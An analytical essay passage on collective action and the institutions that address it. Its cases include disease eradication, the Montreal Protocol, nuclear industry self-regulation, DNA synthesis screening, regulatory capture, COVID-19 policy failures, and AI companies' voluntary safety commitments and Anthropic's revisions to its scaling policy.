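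The disease itself made the task easier. Smallpox has no animal host, it leaves a rash that an untrained person can recognise, and one dose of a cheap, heat-stable vaccine gives years of protection. WHO tried to eradicate malaria in the same period and with the same member states, but mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide, many infected people had no symptoms, and there was no vaccine. WHO gave up its deadline for worldwide eradication in 1969. Better management might have helped, but a coordination body cannot contain cases that go undetected.

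Later negotiations have not gone as smoothly. The Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025 (WHO), but countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The May 2026 Assembly gave negotiators up to another year (PAHO). In September they were still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November they again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and even then WHO will have no power to impose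 lockdowns or vaccine mandates. The annex involves a harder exchange than the smallpox campaign, which had one target, a proven vaccine and an end date, because countries would hand over samples now for a share of vaccines that may not exist for decades.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The damage depends on total global emissions, so a country that kept making CFCs could free-ride on other countries' restraint. It might also profit from that restraint, since factories could move there and export to countries that had stopped production.

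In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit these chemicals. It banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members, which removed the commercial advantage of staying out, as Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains. The ban later extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

An invented example shows how the treaty's trade restrictions change a selfish government's decision. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out, but loses 20 in trade if all its trading partners are members, and proportionately less if only some are. It does better to join once more than half of them have, because its trade losses then exceed 10. Barrett has argued that the restrictions turned the problem into something like a coordination game. Countries could still have got stuck with nobody joining, so the treaty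 was to take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. That way, no government had to give up CFCs alone and hope that others would follow.

Exclusion from trade was a weaker threat to poor countries, which used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes the fund as a response to developing countries' hesitation about the cost of compliance. Richer members also had to transfer the best available substitutes on favourable terms, and poorer members got ten more years to meet their targets. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

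Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and reported production of CFCs has almost ceased. According to a 2022 scientific assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The treaty's designers had several advantages. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was working on substitutes that would sell better if governments banned CFCs. The United States, the treaty's most important member, also had strong reasons to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country did the same. The treaty's main achievement was therefore probably to bring in countries with less to gain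 and to stop production from moving abroad. The trade ban's contribution is hard to measure, because if the threat of it persuaded every country to join, there would be no non-members to punish.

### How scientists caught the makers of CFC-11

Governments report their own CFC production under the Montreal Protocol. It required them to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in foam, for almost every purpose by 2010, and they reported that they had. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall slowly.

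In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues found that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the change. The measurements suggested that somebody was making the gas again, probably in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and many admitted that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

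Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in 2019 with data from stations on the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind had passed over certain areas, and the team used weather models to trace where the gas had come from. They estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

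China's government inspected foam makers and destroyed illegal stocks. Studies published in 2021 found that emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019. Enforcement is the most likely explanation, given the timing and location of the drop, though other causes may have contributed.

The case is a good argument for monitoring that does not rely on the people being monitored, because the factories gained by cheating and a national government may be unaware of a violation or reluctant to report it. Yet detection took about five years and depended on scientific networks outside the treaty. Their stations covered eastern China well but many other regions poorly, so researchers could not locate the rest of the increase. According to EIA (2025), the unexpected emissions led the treaty's members and its fund to identify weaknesses in their institutions, and it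 is still unclear whether those institutions can handle the next set of chemicals.

### Nuclear power

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and avoided serious damage, but nobody clearly warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

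Little radiation escaped, but the accident badly damaged public confidence in every American nuclear plant. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the companies realized that another accident anywhere could lead the government to close them all down. Each company's investment therefore depended on the least careful operator in the country. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

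INPO circulates reports of accidents and near misses, so that staff at a plant in Pennsylvania can learn from a stuck valve in Ohio. It also sends a team of inspectors to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff from other companies, who know the work well enough to notice bad habits, and it spends about two weeks watching how people do their jobs. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, which encourages employees to be frank but prevents the public from checking how a plant scored.

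The grades matter because other executives see them. Rees describes private annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how each company's plants had scored. A chief executive whose plants scored poorly was humiliated in front of people whose businesses those plants endangered. A poor grade could also raise a company's insurance premiums. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price–Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute to compensation if an accident at any reactor causes more damage than its ordinary insurance covers.

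Peer pressure did not always work. INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, made too few changes. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing report that blamed its top managers, and the president and the chief executive soon left. To Rees, the episode shows how much INPO's influence depended on the regulator. Other companies took INPO's advice more seriously because they knew that the NRC, unlike INPO, could close their plants.

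American plants have become much more reliable since then. The average reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It produced 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

The absence of meltdowns is limited evidence of how safe American reactors are. They have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since the accident (100 reactors running for ten years would make 1,000). If the risk had been one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none would be only about 1%, so the true risk was probably lower. If it had been one per 5,000, the chance would be about 41%. The record is therefore consistent with either a very safe industry or a moderately safe one that was lucky.

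INPO's effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes. The NRC tightened its own rules after 1979 and stationed inspectors at plants. Operators gained experience, and in the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which made idle reactors costlier for their owners. Nor does having two inspectorates guarantee safety. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years.

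INPO probably succeeded partly because of features that few industries share. Its members numbered in the dozens and were easy to identify. At first they mostly sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by helping one another. A careless operator also could not quietly move its nuclear plant elsewhere.

### DNA made to order

A biologist who needs a particular piece of DNA can send its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, to a company that will make it. This speeds up work on vaccines and medicines, but it could also help somebody build a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Prevention may fail after a single delivery to a malicious customer.

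Many companies therefore screen orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert decides whether the match matters, and the company checks who the customer is and why they want the material. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies built this system largely by themselves, partly to protect the public and partly to prevent badly written laws.

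Setting up screening for gene synthesis orders was also a collective action problem. In 2006 seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices, and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. This looks like second-order free-riding, though the members may just have had more urgent work. Five firms started a more durable body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in November 2009. Its members agreed to check both orders and customers, keep records for eight years and have a human expert review any possible pathogen or toxin.

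The human review is costly, and it takes up a larger share of an order's price as DNA gets cheaper. If checks cost a company an average of $5 an order, that is 2.5% of a $200 order but 25% of a $20 one. A rival that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner. If screening prevents an attack, everyone benefits, including the rival and its customers. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper method without human review. Critics argued that it would be less effective than what many firms already did, and the companies withdrew it within months. Human review remained the norm that time, partly because firms feared liability and the damage a scandal would do to the whole industry.

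A norm among members does not bind outsiders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without saying so. The paper also finds that when suppliers don't screen, the reason is often cost or the lack of a government policy, not an objection to screening. These firms are closer to careless actors than selfish ones, and free software and clear instructions might get many of them to screen without any threat of punishment.

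Until 2024 the American government relied on voluntary guidance, which it issued in 2010 and revised in 2023. A 2015 review found that compliance was widespread. But it noted that federally funded scientists bought so much DNA that a rule for them would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen. The Biden administration adopted such a rule in 2024. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the White House published the replacement on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after its own deadline.

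Under the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length, verify customers and report suspicious orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test the screening systems, so the government no longer has to rely on companies' own assurances. Laboratories that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives colleagues and administrators a reason to watch one another, much as INPO's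 members do.

The policy does not cover buyers who have no federal money. An estimated 25% of human-pathogen research in the United States is not federally funded, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers with only private customers therefore have little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also revise the policy, and the testing depends on funding from Congress. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would put screening into law, but neither had passed by early December 2026. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

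Major American DNA companies support a law requiring screening across the whole market. Such a law would serve the interests of firms that already screen, because it would impose the same cost on their cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, welcome this support but warn that large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones and could use the rules to protect their market position. They suggest clear public standards and more competition among the companies that sell screening services, so that a small supplier would not have to build its own system.

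The European Union may go further than the United States. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. By August 2026 its government was considering a law that might require checks on customers and orders, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

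No world authority is likely to impose the same duties everywhere, but a large market can spread its rules abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A foreign company that wanted to sell to them would have to follow American rules, and it might then apply the same checks to all its orders. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, although a supplier that does not need American customers could ignore the rules. Even so, some Chinese firms, including the large supplier BGI, have joined the voluntary consortium and say they follow its standards.

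Nobody knows whether screening has prevented an attack. There is no known outbreak caused by DNA bought from a commercial supplier, but this could be because very few people have tried, or because those who tried lacked the skill. Epstein and colleagues note that some experts regard the know-how needed to build a working virus as a major barrier in itself. Legislators therefore cannot judge from the absence of disasters whether voluntary screening is good enough.

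### Learning from famous successes

Smallpox and the ozone layer became standard examples because those efforts worked, which makes it easy to credit the wrong feature for their success. Suppose that 90 of 100 treaties provide for inspections, that ten treaties succeed, and that inspections make no difference. About nine of the ten successes will still have inspections, so a book about only those ten could make inspections seem essential. Readers could discover the mistake only by looking at the 90 failures, most of which also had inspections.

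Failed efforts that began in similar ways, such as the malaria campaign, are therefore especially informative. For INPO, the closest comparison may be Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical manufacturers adopted in the late 1980s. A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the companies feared, like the nuclear operators, that one firm's disaster would turn the public against them all. They wrote codes of conduct, but for years the programme had no independent inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that the programme's members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. A shared reputation was evidently not enough to make them careful. The comparison makes it more plausible that inspections and penalties made nuclear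 operators more careful, but it doesn't prove this, because the two industries differed in many other ways.

A single case can still provide good evidence when the order of events helps show what caused the outcome. The timing of the departures at Peach Bottom, and of the fall in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, is better evidence of what each institution contributed than the final success is.

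Cases can also refute sweeping claims. INPO is a counterexample to the claim that only a state can inspect dangerous businesses effectively, although its dependence on the NRC suggests that the state is still needed. The Montreal Protocol shows that countries with no government above them can bind themselves to a costly rule. But four well-known cases cannot establish how often such institutions succeed. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of attempts chosen without regard to outcome, including the many that ended when volunteers stopped taking part, as the first DNA consortium did.

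## When the institution itself is careless or self-interested

If parents and companies are selfish or badly informed enough to need a mandate, the officials who write and enforce it may be no better, and their mistakes affect everyone it covers. Economists have been developing this objection to institutions since the mid-twentieth century.

### Politics without romance

Public choice theory applies the methods of economics to voters, politicians and officials. Buchanan (2003), one of its founders, recalls in *Public Choice* that economists used to list the ways markets fell short of an ideal and then assume that governments would correct these failures perfectly. Public choice theorists assumed instead that people in government respond to incentives, as they do elsewhere.

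Majority rule can cause waste even if nobody makes a mistake. In an example from Buchanan's colleague Gordon Tullock, farmers vote on repairs to local roads, and the whole community pays. Suppose there are five farmers, and repairing each one's road costs 10 but is worth only 8 to him. No road is worth repairing, yet three farmers can form a majority and vote to repair their own. The bill is 30, or 6 for each of the five. The three gain 2 each, the other two lose 6 each, and the group is worse off by 6.

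Buchanan accepted that people in political roles may act partly for what they consider the general interest, and that economic models therefore predict politics less well than they predict markets. His remedy was also an institution, a constitution with nearly universal support that limits what a majority can do.

### Robust political economy

Boettke and Leeson (2004), in *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, turned this suspicion of officials into a general test. They call a political and economic system robust if it still works when people are neither benevolent nor all-knowing, and they argue that markets pass. A selfish baker still bakes bread because he earns money from it. If a disaster at a distant oil field reduces supply, the price of petrol rises and drivers use less, without needing to know why. Socialist planning fails the test even if the planners mean well,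 because without market prices they cannot tell which uses of labour and materials people value most.

Pennington (2011), in *Robust Political Economy*, argues that when many people decide separately, each mistake does limited damage and others can learn from it, whereas a central authority's mistake affects everyone. People who are free to leave also have some protection against anyone who tries to exploit them. In a reply to critics, Pennington concludes that the best way to meet the test is to decentralise power to the individual.

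Whether dispersed decisions are safer depends on how far the harm from a bad decision spreads. Suppose that any authority has a 10% chance of choosing a bad policy. If one national authority decides, the whole country has a 10% chance of getting the bad policy. If fifty states decide independently, about five will choose it, and they can then copy the other forty-five. This is an advantage if each state's mistake harms only its own residents. But at least one of the fifty will almost certainly choose badly, so dispersing the decision is dangerous if one state's mistake can seriously harm all the others, as in the unilateralist's curse.

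The freedom to leave has a similar limit. A baby too young for the measles vaccine cannot leave a town where measles is spreading the way a customer can leave a bad baker. A parent also has no price from which to learn what her child's vaccination is worth to that baby. Boettke and Leeson were comparing markets with socialist planning, so their conclusion does not carry over to contagious diseases. The markets they describe also depend on enforced property and contract rules, which are themselves institutions. Their argument, like Pennington's, is therefore about how much power an institution should have, and over what.

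### Regulatory capture

Officials may also come to serve the businesses they are supposed to control. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture as a process in which a regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly diverts regulation from the public interest towards its own interests.

The best-known explanation comes from the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described regulation as a product that industries obtain from politicians. His argument depends on a collective action problem among the public. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $1 a year each and brings five companies $2 million each. Each company has a reason to hire lobbyists and contribute to campaigns, but a customer has little reason to give up an afternoon to save a dollar. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that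 Stigler thought companies would usually rather have rules that kept competitors out than subsidies, which they would have to share with newcomers.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states where railways carried freight over shorter distances had stricter limits on truck weight. He inferred that the railways had obtained these limits to hold back a competitor, since trucks compete best on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that thinly populated states tend to have long freight routes and less to fear from heavy trucks, which would produce the same pattern without any lobbying. The theory also fitted poorly with events in the next decade, when the United States removed many of the rules that had protected established airlines and trucking companies.

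Carpenter and Moss think critics diagnose capture far too easily. To establish it, a critic should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused at least part of that move. Showing that an industry profits from a rule is not enough. Large DNA suppliers would gain from a law that made their cheaper rivals screen orders, but the public might gain as well.

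Even proof that an industry has captured its regulator is not necessarily a reason to abolish the regulator. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits but the public still gains overall. They expect weak capture to be much more common.

### Ways to limit the damage

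Defenders of institutions can use Buchanan's own rule against anyone who compares a real regulator with an imaginary public that is careful and well informed. Econlib's *The Other Kind of Romance in Politics* warns admirers of public choice theory that it is also romantic to imagine doing away with politics altogether.

Another reply is that several overlapping authorities can limit the damage any one of them does. As in the model of the unilateralist's curse, harmful proposals get through more easily if each authority can approve them alone, and good ones fail more often if each can veto them. It therefore makes sense to require only one authority's approval when a wrong approval is easy to undo, and every authority's when it could be disastrous.

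Institutions can also make their errors easier to correct. Independent reviewers can check a decision, and published evidence lets outsiders check it too. An expiry date forces officials to justify keeping a rule. Legal protection for dissenters helps employees report mistakes. All of these take time and money, and three recent failures in public health suggest that their usefulness depends on the kind of error.

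### The faulty COVID-19 test

In January 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave the job of developing an American COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no written procedures for making test kits. The lead scientist asked for about twenty more people and got about thirteen, some part-time. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that the CDC sent kits to public laboratories before it had finished checking their quality. To save time, a second CDC laboratory made both the test's ingredients and the viral material for checking its accuracy. The laboratory normally avoided making both at once because the viral material could contaminate the ingredients. Contamination may have caused the kits to fail, but the CDC's own investigation could not establish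 this.

Within days of receiving the test kits in February, some public laboratories found that the kits did not work properly. Laboratories that could not verify their kits could not use them on patients. On February 21 the CDC told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises tests, that only seven public laboratories were using the test. The FDA had learned from the media that few were using it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a 'cost'*.

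Other laboratories could have filled the gap. Private and university laboratories can usually develop tests for their own use, but in this emergency they needed the FDA's authorisation. Las Vegas Sun (2020), reprinting a *New York Times* investigation, reports that public laboratories asked on February 24 for permission to make their own tests. The FDA's commissioner replied two days later that false results could do serious harm, and invited them to apply for authorisation. The agency denied being slow, saying it had authorised two tests within 24 hours of receiving complete applications. It relaxed its rules on February 29.

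Helen Chu and her colleagues at the Seattle Flu Study had spent months collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms. They asked to test the swabs for the new coronavirus. Officials refused because the participants had not explicitly agreed to this and the laboratories were not certified for clinical work. On February 25 the researchers began testing anyway, and they soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently. The state laboratory confirmed the result the next morning.

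Federal officials told Chu to stop. A day later they allowed her team to test new samples, but not the thousands already in storage. On March 2 the university's ethics board decided that it would be unethical not to test and report results during the emergency. A week later state regulators, enforcing federal rules, again ordered the team to stop until it had clinical certification. By then the researchers had tested some of the stored samples and found that the virus had been in the area since at least February 20.

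Nobody knows how many lives earlier testing would have saved, but delay does a lot of harm when an epidemic is growing. If infections double every five days, they multiply by sixteen in twenty days.

Careless preparation at one agency and cautious rules at others caused this failure. Regulatory capture doesn't explain it, because the delay did not serve the testing industry. The kits needed an independent check before the CDC shipped them. Once they had failed, letting other qualified laboratories use their own tests would have helped most. The emergency restriction could also have been written to lapse after two weeks if too few laboratories could test by then.

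Looser rules would also have had drawbacks. A separate 2022 review by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA's later flexibility brought tests to market quickly but let some problematic ones through. The CDC also deserves some credit for producing a working kit by the end of February, less than two months after China published the virus's genetic sequence. But because the CDC was the only supplier, its faulty test left most of the country without any, while a bad test from one of many suppliers would have misled some patients.

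### The dispute over airborne transmission

On March 28, 2020, WHO posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its experts believed that people caught the virus mainly from droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, and from contaminated surfaces. If so, distance and handwashing offer good protection. If the virus also travels in tiny particles that hang in the air, people can catch it from across a room, and ventilation and well-fitting masks matter much more.

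Some evidence for airborne transmission already existed. Earlier that month, 53 of the 61 people at a choir practice in Washington State had probably or certainly caught the virus, apparently from one singer. In July, 239 scientists supported an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton for health authorities to recognise the airborne route. WHO then accepted that such transmission was possible in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but did not describe it clearly in its advice to the public until 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist, said when she left in 2022 that WHO should have spoken clearly about it much earlier.

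WHO had reasons for caution. Many of its advisers on infection control came from hospital medicine, where calling a disease airborne means using special masks and isolation rooms, both of which were scarce. Researchers also found it hard to tell whether people close together had infected one another through droplets or through the air. This uncertainty might have justified delaying a recommendation that everyone wear special masks, but not announcing as a fact that the virus was not airborne.

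Japan's response to COVID-19 supports Pennington's case for dispersed decisions. WHO could advise governments but not overrule them, and by March 2020 Japan was already telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact. Other countries could have copied Japan sooner than they did. A world authority with the power to impose one set of precautions might have prevented Japan from trying its own.

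Protecting dissenters would have added little, since the scientists who disagreed were free to publish and did. But they had no way to make WHO answer them. A review panel that included specialists in how particles move through air, and had to publish its reasons, might have corrected the advice months earlier. An expiry date on the March statement might have done the same, because WHO would then have had to defend the statement with current evidence.

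### Federal vaccine advice in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee of outside experts that advises the CDC on vaccines. He said conflicts of interest had compromised the committee and that replacing every member was necessary to restore public confidence. In January 2026 the CDC announced a new childhood schedule that recommended vaccinating every child against 11 diseases, down from 17. Measles stayed on the list. For others, including flu, rotavirus and hepatitis B, the CDC advised vaccinating children at high risk or leaving the decision to parents and doctors. In August President Trump issued an executive order in a further effort to change the schedule.

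The administration argued that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than similar countries, such as Denmark, which routinely vaccinated children against ten diseases. It said trust in public health had fallen during the pandemic, and that a shorter list backed by stronger evidence would help restore trust and raise uptake of the most important vaccines.

Critics, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied that no new evidence showed the dropped vaccines were unsafe or ineffective. They added that Denmark is a small country with universal health care, which makes it easier to find and treat the children at greatest risk. This matters for hepatitis B because a mother can infect her baby at birth, and some infected American mothers are never tested or have their results overlooked. Reported acute cases among American children and teenagers have fallen by about 99%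 since the country began recommending the vaccine for all infants in 1991.

The critics have the better case on the medical evidence. The administration could be right about trust, but it had little evidence that a shorter list would make parents more willing to accept the remaining vaccines. Parents might equally conclude that officials had been wrong about vaccines all along.

Kennedy essentially accused the old committee of having been captured. Some members had ties to vaccine manufacturers, which is a good reason to require disclosure and to keep members out of certain votes. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of members reporting conflicts had fallen from more than 40% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024. Kennedy also did not show that manufacturers had moved the committee's advice away from the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. Carpenter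 and Moss add that groups other than industry can capture a regulator, so anyone who accuses opponents of vaccination of having done so since 2025 has to meet the same standard.

States share authority over vaccine policy, which limited the effect of the federal changes. They decide which vaccines schoolchildren need, and KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026) reports that a growing number have stopped tying their policies to the CDC's advice. *California maintains school vaccine rules despite Trump order* (Lambert, 2026) reports that California kept its school requirements after the August order and follows the American Academy of Pediatrics' guidelines instead.

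The same independence lets a state weaken its protection. KFF also finds that recent changes in state policy have generally made nonmedical exemptions easier to get. Even if California ignores bad advice from Washington, measles can still reach it from a state with low vaccination coverage. Parents who get conflicting advice from the CDC and their state may also trust neither.

The United States already had an independent review body for vaccine advice, but the secretary could dismiss every member at once. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct, would have made that harder. Stronger protection for dissent might also have helped. Susan Monarez, whom the administration removed as CDC director in August 2025 after less than a month, told senators that Kennedy had demanded she promise in advance to approve the new committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied this.

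Expiry dates would probably have made matters worse. If school vaccine requirements lapsed unless somebody renewed them, an official who opposed vaccines could end them by doing nothing. Florida's measles requirement survived because only the legislature could repeal it. Expiry dates are therefore best suited to emergency restrictions and provisional advice, where the evidence changes quickly.

### Forbidding an act and forbidding people to find out

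If officials wrongly forbid a dangerous act, the public loses its benefits, but people can still collect evidence that the ban is a mistake. A rule that wrongly stops people from discovering a danger or warning others about it, such as a ban on testing, also suppresses the evidence against the rule. Had Chu's team obeyed, Seattle would have had fewer known cases, and the outbreak would have looked smaller than it was.

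For this reason, officials should need a stronger justification to forbid testing or warnings, and someone outside the agency that imposed the ban should hear appeals. The distinction is not always clear, because some ways of finding out are themselves dangerous acts. A scientist who alters a flu virus to learn whether it can spread more easily may create the threat she is studying, whereas testing a swab already in a freezer creates no new virus.

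Testing and warning can still do harm. A false positive could close a school for no reason, and the participants in Seattle had an interest in deciding how researchers used their samples. But officials had milder options than a ban. They could have required a certified laboratory to confirm each positive result, as the state laboratory did overnight. They could also have asked participants for consent before testing stored samples, or asked an ethics board to decide when there was no time to contact participants.

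The same distinction can guide rules for dangerous research. A regulator could require several approvals before a laboratory makes a virus more infectious, but let any technician report a leak without permission.

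## AI companies under voluntary safety commitments

An AI company that writes its own safety rules is both the regulator and the regulated business. Its voluntary commitments are public promises about safety that no law obliges it to make or keep. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act, and rated voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost included them because in practice they govern the most capable systems. The ratings are one person's judgement. Some governments now require companies to publish safety frameworks, but the companies still define most of the standards and run most of the tests.

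### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to share information about risks, guard model weights against theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and test models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

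At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework defining what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy was a list of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

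### Scoring companies against their promises

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each of the sixteen companies had kept its promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%.

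These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promises, but good evidence that outsiders often can't tell whether they kept them.

Some promises seem to have changed what companies did. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, since a biological attack planned with Claude would have been a disaster for the company too. It also said it could implement the safeguards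 at a reasonable cost, so they were not a severe test of its promise.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version without that promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

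Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company kept its existing safeguards as commitments that do not depend on anyone else. It made stricter measures, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state-backed hackers, recommendations for the whole industry.

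Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors. The first two in this table apply only to models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with a comparable model can show strong safety | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
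| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In models of technology races, the most dangerous case is a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic made no specific promise to delay in that case. It wrote only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the table does not cover.

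The promise about safe competitors is also harder to trigger than it looks, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. If Anthropic has four such competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show strong safety, the chance that all four can is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Conditional promises can sustain cooperation when companies can check on each other, but no company will go first if each waits for proof about all its rivals.

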